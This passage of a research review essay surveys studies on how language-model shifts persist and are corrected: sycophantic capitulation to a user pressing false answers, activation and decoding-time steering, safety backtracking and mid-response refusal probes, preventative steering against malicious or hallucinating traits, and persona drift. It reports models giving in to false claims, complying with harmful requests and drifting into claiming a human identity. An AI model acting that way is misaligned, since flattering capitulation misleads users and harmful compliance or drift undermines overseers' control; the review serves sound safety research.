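The hysteresis gap measures context carry-over rather than strict hysteresis, because the text pressing the wrong answer is still in the input when the model answers after a reset. The gap disappeared when Shnaidman deleted all of that text.

The model's own wrong answers are also in the context, and Shnaidman acknowledges that the experiments can't separate their influence from the user's. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, came closer to separating the two. They first checked that a model could answer a factual question correctly in two wordings. A scripted user then pressed a false answer up to four times, until the model adopted it. They saved the conversation at that point, edited its history in different ways, and asked the question again, telling the model to disregard any prior claims. The table shows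 the results for Llama 3.2 3B.

| What the model could still read | Correct answers, of 46 |
|---|---|
| The full history | 7 |
| The full history, with neutral text in place of the last pressing message | 9 |
| The history without the last pressing message and the model's wrong reply | 20 |
| Only the original question and the model's correct first answer | 23 |
| No history | 42 |

Replacing the last message in which the user pressed the wrong answer made almost no difference as long as the model's wrong reply stayed in the history. Deleting the reply as well doubled the number of correct answers. This suggests that the reply did more to sustain the error than the message that prompted it, although earlier messages pressing the wrong answer could still have contributed in both cases.

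Oddly, the model often failed when the history contained only its own correct answer, perhaps because the instruction to disregard prior claims made it abandon that answer too. If so, some of the failure to recover comes from the wording of the repair and not from the false claim. In a later rerun with corrected settings, Llama gave 16 correct answers with the full history, 32 with only the correct exchange and 41 with no history. The ordering stayed the same, but the size of the effect evidently depends on details of the set-up.

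*The Cost of Conversation*, a 2026 study of video question answering, also found that a model's wrong earlier replies biased its later answers. Deleting the model's replies raised accuracy in all six models tested, by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points.

Models differ greatly in how long the error lasts. Llama 3.2 3B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model adopted the false answer at similar rates (96% and 93%). When Dutta and colleagues asked again with the conversation history in place, Llama answered correctly in 24 of 300 cases, the DeepSeek model in all 62, and Qwen 3.5 4B in 185 of 199. The question sets differed, but that can hardly explain such a large difference in recovery.

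Waiting seems to help recovery. After milder disagreement from the user, Llama answered correctly in 24 of 47 cases when asked immediately and in 33 when asked after five neutral exchanges, compared with 39 in a fresh conversation. This fits carry-over better than a stable wrong state, but 47 cases are only suggestive, and a longer wait would be a better test.

A user could usually undo the error by stating the correct answer, even without supporting it. Across three models, this worked in 108 of 115 cases, which counts against the idea that the models were locked into the wrong answer. The result doesn't allow a fair comparison between the effort needed to correct a model and the effort needed to mislead it, because a true correction agrees with the model's existing knowledge.

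Evidence led to correct answers much less reliably when the user also made a new false claim. Dutta and colleagues had the user make another false correction and supplied a verified passage that contradicted it, and only 24 of 115 answers were correct. The trusted evidence in Shnaidman's test may have worked so well partly because the user had stopped pressing the wrong answer by then.

### How much steering would it take?

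Shnaidman tried no activation steering, so the experiments give no strength for reversing the shift. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a formula from which one can estimate it. They filled the context of Llama-3.1-8B with up to 128 questions about whether it would say a certain statement. Each came with the answer that a given persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, would give. They then measured the probability that the model would answer a new question as the persona would, at different steering strengths. Their formula is

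$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $p$ is that probability, $m$ is the steering strength and $N$ is the number of examples. The left side is the log-odds, which is zero when $p$ is one half. The constant $b$ is the log-odds with no examples and no steering, $a$ is the effect of one unit of steering, and $\gamma$ is the weight of the examples. The exponent contains a discount $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which makes each further example count for less than the one before.

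In Bayesian terms, steering changes the persona's prior probability, and the examples are evidence for the persona. The two effects add in log-odds. After fitting the four constants, Bigelow and colleagues predicted the model's average behaviour at held-out steering strengths. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98, and it was about as high for Qwen and Gemma models of similar size and for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

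To find the strength needed to reverse a belief, set the left side to the target log-odds $L$ and solve for $m$:

$$m = -\frac{b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} - L}{a}$$

In an invented example, $a = 2$, $b = -3$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, and the target probability is 0.20, which gives $L = -1.39$.

| Contrary examples in the context | Probability without steering | Counter-steering needed to reach 0.20 |
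|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | none |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.2 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 1.2 |
| 36 | 0.95 | 2.2 |
| 64 | 0.993 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 4.2 |

The required strength here grows with the square root of the number of examples, so each further unit of strength offsets more examples than the last (12, then 20, 28 and 36). It still grows without limit, whereas the required correction levelled off in the earlier invented model of the essay case, where praise depended on its share of the text.

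Steering Llama had the predicted effect only up to a strength of about 3 on three of the persona sets, and up to about 1.5 on two others. Beyond that, the answers drifted towards a probability of one half, even with many examples in the context. If the limit in the invented case were 3, no usable strength would bring the probability to 0.20 after about 58 examples. An engineer who steered harder might see the probability drop from 0.99 to 0.5 and mistake random answers for a partial reversal.

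The formula depends on the past only through the examples in the context, so it gives the same probability whether the steering has been on from the start or has only just begun. Reversing the behaviour after 64 examples takes sixteen times as much steering as after four, but this is not hysteresis, because removing the examples removes the need for the extra steering. Near the boundary, a few more examples change the probability a great deal, so the behaviour can switch abruptly, but it switches back at the same point.

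This also means that early steering has no advantage in the formula if someone else supplies the text. Countering 64 examples takes a strength of 3.2 whether steering starts early or late. Early steering helps when the model writes the text itself, because it can stop contrary examples from accumulating. A conversation with an insistent user contains both kinds of text, so steering from the start could prevent the model's own wrong replies but not the user's messages.

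Shnaidman's figures for Mistral on MMLU-Pro give a rough estimate of the counter-steering needed. The average probabilities correspond to log-odds of −2.3 in the clean conversation, 2.4 after pressing and 1.1 after the reset. Pressing added 4.7 units, and the reset removed 1.3 of them. Counter-steering would have to remove the other 3.4, which would take a strength of 1.7 if $a$ were 2. The questions differ widely, so a vector of that strength would overcorrect some answers and leave others wrong.

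The value of $a$ may not stay constant over a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent a statement as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual at the end, and that steering along the same direction can have very different effects depending on when it is applied. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to averages over 100 sets of examples that all favoured the same persona, so a real conversation with claims on both sides may follow it less closely.

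Experiments on steering against sycophancy have had mixed results. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reduced the rate at which Llama 3 8B gave in from 96.1% to 25.1% in one setting that cited several authorities, but *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no usable direction for giving in to pushback. A lower rate of giving in is evidence about preventing a wrong answer, not about reversing one. A test of reversal would let the model give in, have the user withdraw the claim, and then look for the lowest steering strength that restores the clean probability.

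Such steering could also make a model ignore corrections it ought to accept. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that giving in to a user is one case of a generally useful habit of revising answers when the context contains new information. They found that models gave more weight to sources that seemed more reliable, though they don't assume that models follow Bayes' rule. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion in 21% of cases and a suggestion from a source described as trustworthy in 27%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Prompts against sycophancy reduced adoption of both kinds of suggestion, and activation steering did the same in two open-weight models.

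Deleting the conversation has the same drawback, but to a greater degree. Dutta and colleagues tested a policy that discards the conversation whenever the model reverses an answer, then asks the question again in two wordings and abstains if the answers disagree. The policy removed the last 2 persistent errors in 200 cases. On a separate set of 200 genuine corrections, it reduced the number of correct answers from 163 to zero because it discarded the corrections with the rest of the conversation.

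### Restoring an agent's self-description

The same question arises for agents that keep a written description of their own character and a memory of past interactions. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, changed an agent's description from careful to quick and decisive, let it accumulate memories, and then restored the original description without clearing the memory. A second model rated how strongly the agent's answers to five workplace problems showed the decisive style. The score was 2.0 with the original description, 7.0 after the edit and 5.4 after the restoration. Tallam calls the share of the shift that remained the hysteresis ratio:

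$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$$

This is context carry-over again. The memories came from interactions in which users rewarded speed and confidence, and the agent could still read them after the restoration. The figure is also very rough, since it comes from only five problems and one judge. A useful control would be an agent that gathers its memories from the same users but never has the edited description. If it also scored 5.4, the edit itself would have had no lasting effect.

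Tallam ran a second test with two other models and no judge, measuring how far the meaning of each answer had moved from the original agent's. By this measure the ratios were 0.78 and 0.80. But the memory in this test was a set of 50 generic technical questions and answers that Tallam had written in advance. After the restoration, the agent's input differed from the original only by that set and contained nothing from the edited description. The higher ratios therefore show that irrelevant text in the context changes a model's answers, and can't show that the edit persisted. Tallam accepts that the test doesn't separate a lasting effect of the edit from a general sensitivity to context, and plans a larger experiment with irrelevant filler of the same length as a control.

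## Changing or rewinding the text instead of the activations

In several of the experiments so far, a shift lasted mainly because the text showing it was still in the context. Decoding-time control acts on that text directly, by changing which words the model adds or by removing words it has already written.

### Reweighting the next word

Before the software draws a token, the model gives each candidate $x$ a probability $P(x)$. A common form of decoding-time control multiplies this by a score $s(x)$, raised to a strength $\omega$, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

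$$P_{\text{new}}(x) \propto P(x)\, s(x)^{\omega}$$

The early methods differ mainly in where the score comes from. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) gets this score from a small language model that can write in either a wanted or an unwanted style. Bayes' rule turns the model's predictions for the two styles into the probability that the text, with the candidate added, belongs to the wanted one. Guiding a model four times as large took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 without guidance and 3.1 for an earlier method that adjusted the activations at every step.

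Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, scored each candidate by the predicted chance that the finished text would have the desired property, which lets the method prepare for a requirement that applies only later. When asked to complete a couplet with the right metre and rhyme, it wrote "pretty" before "clear" so that the rhyme fell on the tenth syllable. It met all the requirements in 44% of couplets, compared with 0% for the unguided model.

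*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) computed the score as the ratio of two probabilities, one from a model trained on wanted text and one from a model trained on unwanted text. With a strength of 2, the chance that GPT-2 would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 52% to 13%.

Newer methods can work without a second language model. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often each token occurs in text with a desired trait, such as politeness, than in other text. At each step, they picked the likely next tokens that scored highest on this measure and added a constant to their logits, which the model converts into probabilities. On Llama 3.1 8B, the output matched the requested reading level in 84.5% of cases, compared with 37.1% for a written instruction. But the model had not been trained to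 follow instructions, so the written instruction was a weak baseline.

A filter can also leave most of the probabilities alone. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, trained a classifier to estimate the value of a partial response, which is the probability that the model would finish it safely if left alone. Merrill and Srivastava estimated the same kind of probability for deception by resampling. The filter bars every token that would take the value below a threshold $c$. If a prompt leads to a safe response with probability $p$, the share of safe responses that the filter disturbs is at most

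$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

With $p = 0.95$, this limit is 5% for a threshold of 0.5 and 21% for a threshold of 0.8. The limit assumes exact values, but a learned classifier only estimates them, so Einbinder and colleagues set its threshold using held-out safe responses.

This filter is better suited to keeping a response above the threshold than to bringing it back up. The response's current value is the average of the values that the possible next tokens would lead to, weighted by their probabilities, so a response above the threshold always has at least one permitted token. Once the value has fallen below the threshold, the filter may reject every token, leaving none to sample.

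### How the push grows after a shift

Multiplying the odds of an outcome by some factor adds the log of that factor to its log-odds, so we can calculate the push a given change requires. Suppose the next word will be English with probability 0.4 and we want to raise this to 0.5. The odds must rise by a factor of 1.5, which takes a push of $\ln 1.5 = 0.41$. If a Chinese opening has cut the probability to 0.001, the factor is 999 and the push is 6.9, about seventeen times as large. By comparison, An and colleagues found that a push of 1.5 worked best for reading level.

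Even a very strong push may not work. Liu, Sap and colleagues removed the least likely candidates before applying their scores, to keep the text fluent. An English word with a probability of 0.001 would usually be removed at that step, and no steering strength could then make the model choose it.

Their sentiment experiment compares neutral prompts with prompts that already lean the wrong way, at the same strength of 3.2:

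| Wanted sentiment | Prompts | Share with wanted sentiment, unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Neutral | 50% | 94% |
| Positive | Negative | 0% | 36% |
| Negative | Neutral | 50% | 96% |
| Negative | Positive | 1% | 64% |

Measured in log-odds, steering was no weaker against an opposing prompt, although it looks much weaker. Steering towards negative sentiment changed the log-odds by about 3.2 on neutral prompts and 5.3 on positive ones. The second figure is probably too high, because Liu, Sap and colleagues chose the positive prompts for their extreme unsteered results. Even if the true starting share of negative results was 3%, the change was about 4.1. The opposing prompts seem to have needed more steering because they started further from the target, and there is no sign that each unit of steering had less effect on them. These prompts came from web pages, so the experiment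 doesn't show what happens when a model has produced the opposing text itself.

A small correction just before a model switches languages may be enough to keep it in the right one. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied models that slip into the wrong language mid-sentence. When Qwen3-8B was about to do this, its three most likely next tokens included one in the right language 99% of the time. The researchers trained a small network to predict which groups of scripts are acceptable next, and blocked tokens from all other groups. This reduced the share of translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters from 4.5% to 0.1%, while a written warning reduced it only to 4.2%.

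This gate prevents switches but does not reverse them, because it always permits the script of the previous word. If a Chinese word gets through, the next word can also be Chinese. The gate would also block some acceptable switches. It allowed 86.7% of the switches into English that human annotators had judged natural.

### Why the first words matter so much for safety

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mostly affects the opening of a response. They compared models' next-token probabilities on harmful answers before and after safety training. The probabilities differed strongly at the first few tokens and much less after that.

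An opening can also make a model without safety training behave safely. When Qi and colleagues forced such models to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% on Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% on Gemma. The models followed the opening, as OLMo did in Zhu and Zhu's experiment after steering one token made it begin with "Sorry".

Several decoding methods focus on the first few tokens of a response. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) describes SafeDecoding, a 2024 method that mixes the model's next-token probabilities with those of a copy trained for safety. SafeDecoding mixes only the first few tokens, to save computation and preserve quality, according to *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025). These reasons are practical and don't imply that the same mixing would fail later in a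 response. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) also adjusts only the first few steps, and *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (2026) sets the first tokens outright.

Safety training may have a weak effect later in a response partly because models are rarely trained to recover from a harmful beginning. Qi and colleagues point out that people rarely write training examples in which a response begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. A model that has learned to refuse at once also seldom produces harmful beginnings, so later training hardly ever penalises what follows them. When Qi and colleagues added examples of late refusals, safety training affected later parts of the response.

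More recent training methods also suppress unsafe responses beyond the first few tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe response. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression was 9.0 with training in stages and 3.3 with a standard method. Some of the difference between preventing and reversing a harmful response therefore comes from the training data, and developers can reduce it.

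### Training a model to discard its text

In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to abandon a response that had begun badly. The model writes a special reset marker and starts again, and the software shows the user only what follows the marker.

The training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to follow an unsafe beginning with the marker and a safe answer, without learning to produce the unsafe beginning. In the second, it trained on pairs of responses and learned to prefer resetting after unsafe text and continuing after safe text. After the first stage alone, Llama-3-8B reset only 0.2% of its responses to the safety prompts, compared with 49.9% after both stages.

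The table shows the share of unsafe responses to 1,033 prompts. The ordinary models had the same two stages of training, but without resets.

| Model | Ordinary | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, always taking the likeliest token | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, random sampling | 14.4% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, always taking the likeliest token | 10.8% | 6.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B, random sampling | 25.2% | 7.6% |

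Resets helped most under random sampling, which produces bad openings more often. They also did better than drawing two responses from the ordinary model and keeping the safer one.

Many of the resets were probably unnecessary. Llama reset half of its responses to these prompts, although only about one in twenty responses from the ordinary model was unsafe. On prompts unrelated to safety, the models almost never reset. On the safety prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first useful word, and the system produced about 12% fewer useful tokens per second. Lowering the marker's logit by 5 recovered most of this loss with little effect on safety, while lowering it by 20 doubled the share of unsafe responses.

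Starting again is wasteful if only one sentence in a long text is faulty. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) proposes returning to any point in the response and replacing only the faulty passage. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model outputs the type of violation, then the number of recent tokens to delete.

### Restoring a refusal deep in a response

A model can still refuse hundreds of tokens into a harmful response if something prompts it to start again. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) does this by inserting the marker that normally opens the model's turn in a conversation. Safety training ties the choice between refusing and complying to this marker, so inserting it mid-response triggers that choice again.

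The method has two versions. In the first, called Rethinking, the software pauses at regular intervals, for instance every 100 tokens, and makes a temporary copy of the response with the marker added. The model continues the copy for up to 20 tokens. If it refuses, the software stops the response and returns the refusal. Otherwise, the software discards the copy and resumes the original response. In the second version, a linear probe reads the activations at the inserted marker and stops the response if they indicate harm, without generating any extra text.

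The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B. The harmful responses came from four sets of requests and were already 500 tokens long at the check.

| Defence | Harmful responses stopped | False alarms, seven ordinary benchmarks | False alarms, harmless questions with alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 1.3% | 0% to 1.5% | 14.0% |
| Training on late refusals | 47% to 61% | 0% to 2.0% | 12.8% |
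| Rethinking | 79% to 94% | 0% to 0.6% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe | 99.7% to 100% | 0% to 1.8% | 0.4% |

False alarms in the first two rows are refusals in the model's normal output, while those in the last two are alarms at the checks, so they are only loosely comparable. For the probe, "stopped" means only that the classifier raised an alarm, whether or not the model would have refused.

The Rethinking result is more direct evidence about reversal, because all the harmful text was still in the context, along with its keys and values, yet a few inserted tokens usually brought the refusal back. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of harmful text, but more than 95% of the time with the inserted marker, even after 500 tokens. The models had evidently not become locked into a harmful state. The harmful text made them unlikely to refuse while continuing that response,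 but had much less effect on how they would begin a new one.

Waiting also made harm easier to recognise. Immediately after the prompt, the activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped. As the response grew, the two groups separated at the inserted marker but overlapped more at the last word the model had written. A detector that reads only the activations at that last word may therefore miss information available at the marker.

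Each check with the probe takes about 25 milliseconds because it reuses the stored keys and values. Ten checks in a 1,000-token response would add about a quarter of a second. A separate safety model has to read the whole text at each check, which took nearly 500 milliseconds for a 10,000-token response.

The probe also kept working after further training. When a response was already 100 tokens into harmful text, the model trained on late refusals refused 90% of the time, but only 10% after 50 steps of harmless fine-tuning. After 1,000 steps, the probe still detected more than 99% of these responses.

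### What rewinding can and cannot undo

Counter-steering has to outweigh the shifted text, which stays in the context. Rewinding deletes that text and its stored keys and values, so steering only has to prevent the shift rather than reverse it. In the language example, deleting the Chinese opening returns the probability of English to 0.4 and reduces the necessary push from 6.9 to 0.41.

Deleting Chinese text does not by itself stop the model from switching to Chinese again. If the model has a 0.4 probability of avoiding Chinese at that point, resampling alone brings Chinese back 60% of the time, and three independent attempts all turn out Chinese 22% of the time. Mild steering after the rewind reduces this risk. Cheng, Gan and colleagues went back ten tokens and steered the model as it rewrote them, which worked much better than steering from the point of detection.

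The rewind also has to go back far enough. In the essay example, deleting only the fourth sentence of the reasoning leaves the probability of undeserved praise at 0.70, because the third sentence had already raised it. Deleting both returns it to 0.15. If the cause is in the user's messages, rewinding the response won't remove it; only deleting that part of the conversation history will.

By this standard, the resets of Zhang, Chi and colleagues are not true rewinds, because the discarded text stays in the model's context while it writes the new answer, although the user never sees that text. The researchers suggest that the discarded text may even help by showing the model what to avoid. Spontaneous recovery in steered models likewise begins with off-topic text that the model can read. A bad passage can evidently help a model correct itself if the model has learned to treat the passage as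 a mistake.

Rewinding cannot take back an email an agent has sent or a sentence the user has read. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that a few harmful words may reach the user before their method stops the response. They suggest running the check just before an agent acts, when stopping it still prevents the consequence. Similarly, a system can hold back each passage of text until it passes a check, though this delays the response.

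### Choosing when a word becomes final

In an ordinary language model, each token becomes part of the context as soon as the software samples it. Masked diffusion models instead start with a row of blanks and predict a word for every blank at once. The software makes one or a few of these predictions permanent, and the model predicts the remaining blanks again. Only the permanent words enter its input at the next step, so a provisional word causes no context carry-over.

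The software can therefore steer by choosing which predictions to keep. Aigueperse, Buurmeijer and colleagues (2026), in *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation*, tested this. They ranked the provisional words by

$$\text{rank score} = \lambda \times \text{confidence} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{contribution}$$

where confidence is the model's probability for the word. To find a word's contribution, they delete it from the provisional text and measure how far a target score falls, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The target might be the probability that a classifier assigns to a given sentiment. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.75, one word has a confidence of 0.9 and a contribution of 0.2, and another has 0.8 and 1.0. Their rank scores are 0.725 and 0.85, so the second word becomes permanent first, although the model is less sure of it.

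On LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.5 raised the sentiment score from 0.35 to 0.63. Both settings fixed one word per step over 60 steps, with no activation steering. On Dream-7B, the score rose from 0.30 to 0.71, and perplexity rose from 7.0 to 8.0. Reordering also increased the effect of activation steering, from 0.44 to 0.80 with a difference-of-averages vector on Dream. But each steering method had a single fixed strength, so stronger steering might have achieved as much without reordering. Scoring all the deletions added 49% to the running time in one test.

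Aigueperse and colleagues also varied how many words became permanent at each step, from one to three. One rule fixed more words when the provisional text was already close to the target and fewer when it was not. For image captions, this rule raised the target score by 0.24 compared with a random schedule of the same average length, but it also raised perplexity by 2.5. They call a schedule competitive unless the random one beats it on both measures. All 15 of their settings passed, but the test is lenient because any schedule that trades fluency for control will pass.

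These experiments changed the order and pace at which words became final, but did not test reversing those choices. Other diffusion samplers can turn final words back into blanks. This can remove one unwanted word from the middle of a text and keep everything written after it, which rewinding an ordinary model cannot do.

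## Shifts of character: preventing them compared with correcting them

The shifts described so far happened within a single run or conversation, and many lasted because of text in the context. Further training can also shift a model's general character, for instance by making it more prone to flattery or more malicious. This kind of shift is in the weights, so it affects every conversation. Researchers have directly compared preventing such shifts with correcting them.

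### Steering against a trait or towards it

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarises a paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues on steering vectors for character traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The software builds a vector from only the trait's name and a description. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method and describes its steps. A language model answers questions that tend to bring out the trait, once with instructions to show it and once with instructions to avoid it, and a judge model filters the answers. The trait vector for each layer is the difference between the two sets' average activations over all response tokens.

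Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, by training them further on small datasets that produced unwanted traits. Even wrong answers to maths problems could produce these traits. To correct the shift, they subtracted the trait vector while the fine-tuned model wrote. To prevent it, they added the trait vector during fine-tuning and left it out afterwards, which they call preventative steering. Both methods reduced the traits, but correction also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, while prevention lowered it little or not at all.

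According to Chen and colleagues, steering towards a trait during training keeps it out of the model because the weights no longer have to supply it. In an invented one-dimensional example, suppose the training texts are easiest to predict when the activation along the trait direction is 1. The weights supply an amount $w$, steering supplies $c$, and training adjusts $w$ to reduce the error $(1 - w - c)^2$. Without steering, $w$ rises from 0 to 1. With $c = 1$, the error is already 0, so $w$ stays at 0, and the model has no more of the trait than before once the steering vector is removed. With $c = 1.5$, training lowers $w$ to −0.5.

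Grant and colleagues checked this explanation on Qwen2.5-7B, using a set of malicious answers. The model predicted the training texts best at a steering strength of 0.75. At a strength of 2 it predicted them worse than with no steering, yet it ended up less malicious than at lower strengths. This fits the case of $c = 1.5$, where the vector supplies too much of the trait and training counteracts the excess. But the example is too simple, because it implies that a strength of 0.75 should prevent the trait entirely. At a strength of 1, the model still scored 63.3 out of 100 for malice, compared with 91.7 without steering. Training evidently also teaches the trait in ways that a single direction doesn't capture.

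Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, report figures for both prevention and correction on a task where the fine-tuning was also useful. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff and looked for the steering strength that returned its hallucination score to the original level of about 20 out of 100.

| | Strength needed | Accuracy on the new facts | Loss on MMLU |
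|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 6% | – |
| Fine-tuning without steering | – | 93% | – |
| Correction at run time | 2.0 | 37% | substantial |
| Prevention during fine-tuning | 1.25 | 79% | little or none |

Fine-tuning added 87 points of accuracy, of which prevention kept 73 and correction kept 31. Chen and Arditi suggest that the model represents new facts and invented ones similarly, since both lie outside what it learned earlier. That would explain why subtracting the hallucination vector also suppressed the new facts.

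The strengths of 1.25 and 2.0 belong to different kinds of intervention, so they don't show how much harder correction is than prevention. Prevention changes how the training data alter the weights and needs no steering afterwards, whereas correction must be applied to every later response because it leaves the weights unchanged. The comparison therefore varies the method as well as the timing. It also doesn't show whether to steer before or after a shift within a conversation, since each intervention covers a whole training run or whole responses.

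Correction at run time has also worked on a larger model. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering towards honesty lowered this rate and partly restored the model's alignment score. The steering vector came from the model before fine-tuning, so the honesty direction still worked after fine-tuning. The study did not include a preventative treatment for comparison.

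### Side effects of prevention

Like prevention at run time, preventative steering acts even where nothing would have gone wrong. Chen and Arditi also used it while training on correct medical answers, data that did not produce the traits, and MMLU accuracy hardly changed.

MMLU doesn't measure other side effects. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that induced sycophancy or hallucination, and also measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. The table gives their results for the hallucination data. "Harmful requests" is the share of such requests that succeeded on HarmBench, a standard safety test.

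| Model | Harmful requests, no steering | Harmful requests, strongest steering | Hallucination, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The steering changed refusals much more than it changed hallucination, while MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of steering strengths. The models became safer, but Tang and colleagues suggest this may be only because fine-tuning on the hallucination data had weakened their refusals. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and their direction differed between safety tests. On Qwen2.5-14B, harmful compliance fell slightly on one test and rose from 42% to 59% on another. Each figure comes from a single run.

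Chen and Arditi brought hallucination back to its original level, but they steered every layer, while Tang and colleagues steered only one and used different training data. Grant and colleagues also steered a single layer and found hallucination hard to prevent (it scored 86.0 with steering and 99.3 without). Tang and colleagues also tested run-time steering, but on the original models, which had never acquired the traits, so those tests don't measure correction.

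### Prevention and removal at the same strength

Grant and colleagues made a fairer comparison by applying both treatments during training. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on malicious answers until it scored 91.7 for malice. They then trained both this model and the original on the malicious data, using the same vector at the same strengths. They also tested inoculation prompting, in which each training example comes with a prompt that asks for the trait, and the prompt is removed after training. The scores in the last column follow from the reductions they report.

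| Added during fine-tuning | Final malice, starting from the original model | Final malice, starting from the malicious model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.7 | 91.4 |
| Vector at strength 2 | 33.3 | 30.4 |
| Vector at strength 9 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| One of three prompts, drawn for each example | 31.6 | 90.7 |
| The same prompt for every example | 1.7 | at least 89.8 |

Removing malice with the vector took no more steering than preventing it. At every strength tried from both starting points, the two reductions in malice were within 2.8 points of each other. The one-dimensional example behaves the same way, because $w$ settles at $1 - c$ from any starting value. Such a system has no hysteresis because it has only one resting point for each input.

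The single prompt prevented almost all of the malice in the original model but removed at most 1.6 points from the malicious one. In a model with milder malice (a score of 34.3), single prompts did remove some, leaving its score 4.8 points lower than training with no prompt did. The vector left it 28.2 points lower.

The training signal partly explains this. The malicious data push the model towards malice along the trait direction. The vector reversed this push, while the prompts reduced it nearly to zero. With no push either way, we would expect both ordinary and malicious models to stay as they were. But when Grant and colleagues deleted the push along this direction and used no other defence, the model still became malicious (89.6 against 90.0). Reversing the push reduced the score to 0.5. The prompts must therefore also prevent malice in some other way.

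The results with prompts look like hysteresis, since the same data and prompts led to different characters depending on where the model started. But they could also reflect a lag. With three prompts, the original model's malice rose gradually during training, whereas with the vector it levelled off early. Longer training might have made the models from the two starting points more alike, and three passes through the data are too few to rule this out.

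At the same vector strength, prevention and removal may have different side effects. Grant and colleagues measured those of prevention by putting every malicious answer in capital letters, a harmless habit that the model should still be able to learn. Without steering, 99.4% of the model's letters were capitals after training. This fell to 50.8% at strength 2 and 11.5% at strength 3, so strong prevention also blocked much of what was harmless in the data. They did not repeat the test on the malicious model, so the side effects of removal are unknown.

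### The default character and how it drifts

A long conversation can shift a model away from its trained character without changing its weights. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction in activation space along which this happens in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer the same 240 questions as each of 275 characters, from consultant to ghost. They used a judge model to remove answers that were out of character, then averaged the activations for each character. These averages differed most between characters similar to the usual helpful assistant, such as reviewers and analysts, and fantastical or theatrical ones.

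The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation when it answers as itself, minus its average activation over the characters it fully played. Steering models away from the assistant made them more willing to take on a new identity. Qwen, for example, began to claim a human birthplace. Models steered towards the assistant were less likely to comply with prompts that used a harmful character to draw out harmful answers.

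Lu and colleagues tested which conversations cause drift by having other language models play the user, in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each of four subjects. Coding and writing help kept the models near the assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them steadily away from it. The user messages that moved a model furthest away were emotional disclosures, demands that it describe its experience, pressure to reflect on its own nature, and requests for a particular literary voice.

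Drift of this kind may depend more on what the user is saying now than on how far the model has already moved. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position in its next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends most strongly on the latest message. The 10% figure adds little to this conclusion, because the change also depends on the previous user message, which the analysis left out. Successive messages also resemble each other, so the latest one carries information about earlier ones. Adding the model's previous position to the analysis would show directly whether past drift has its own effect.

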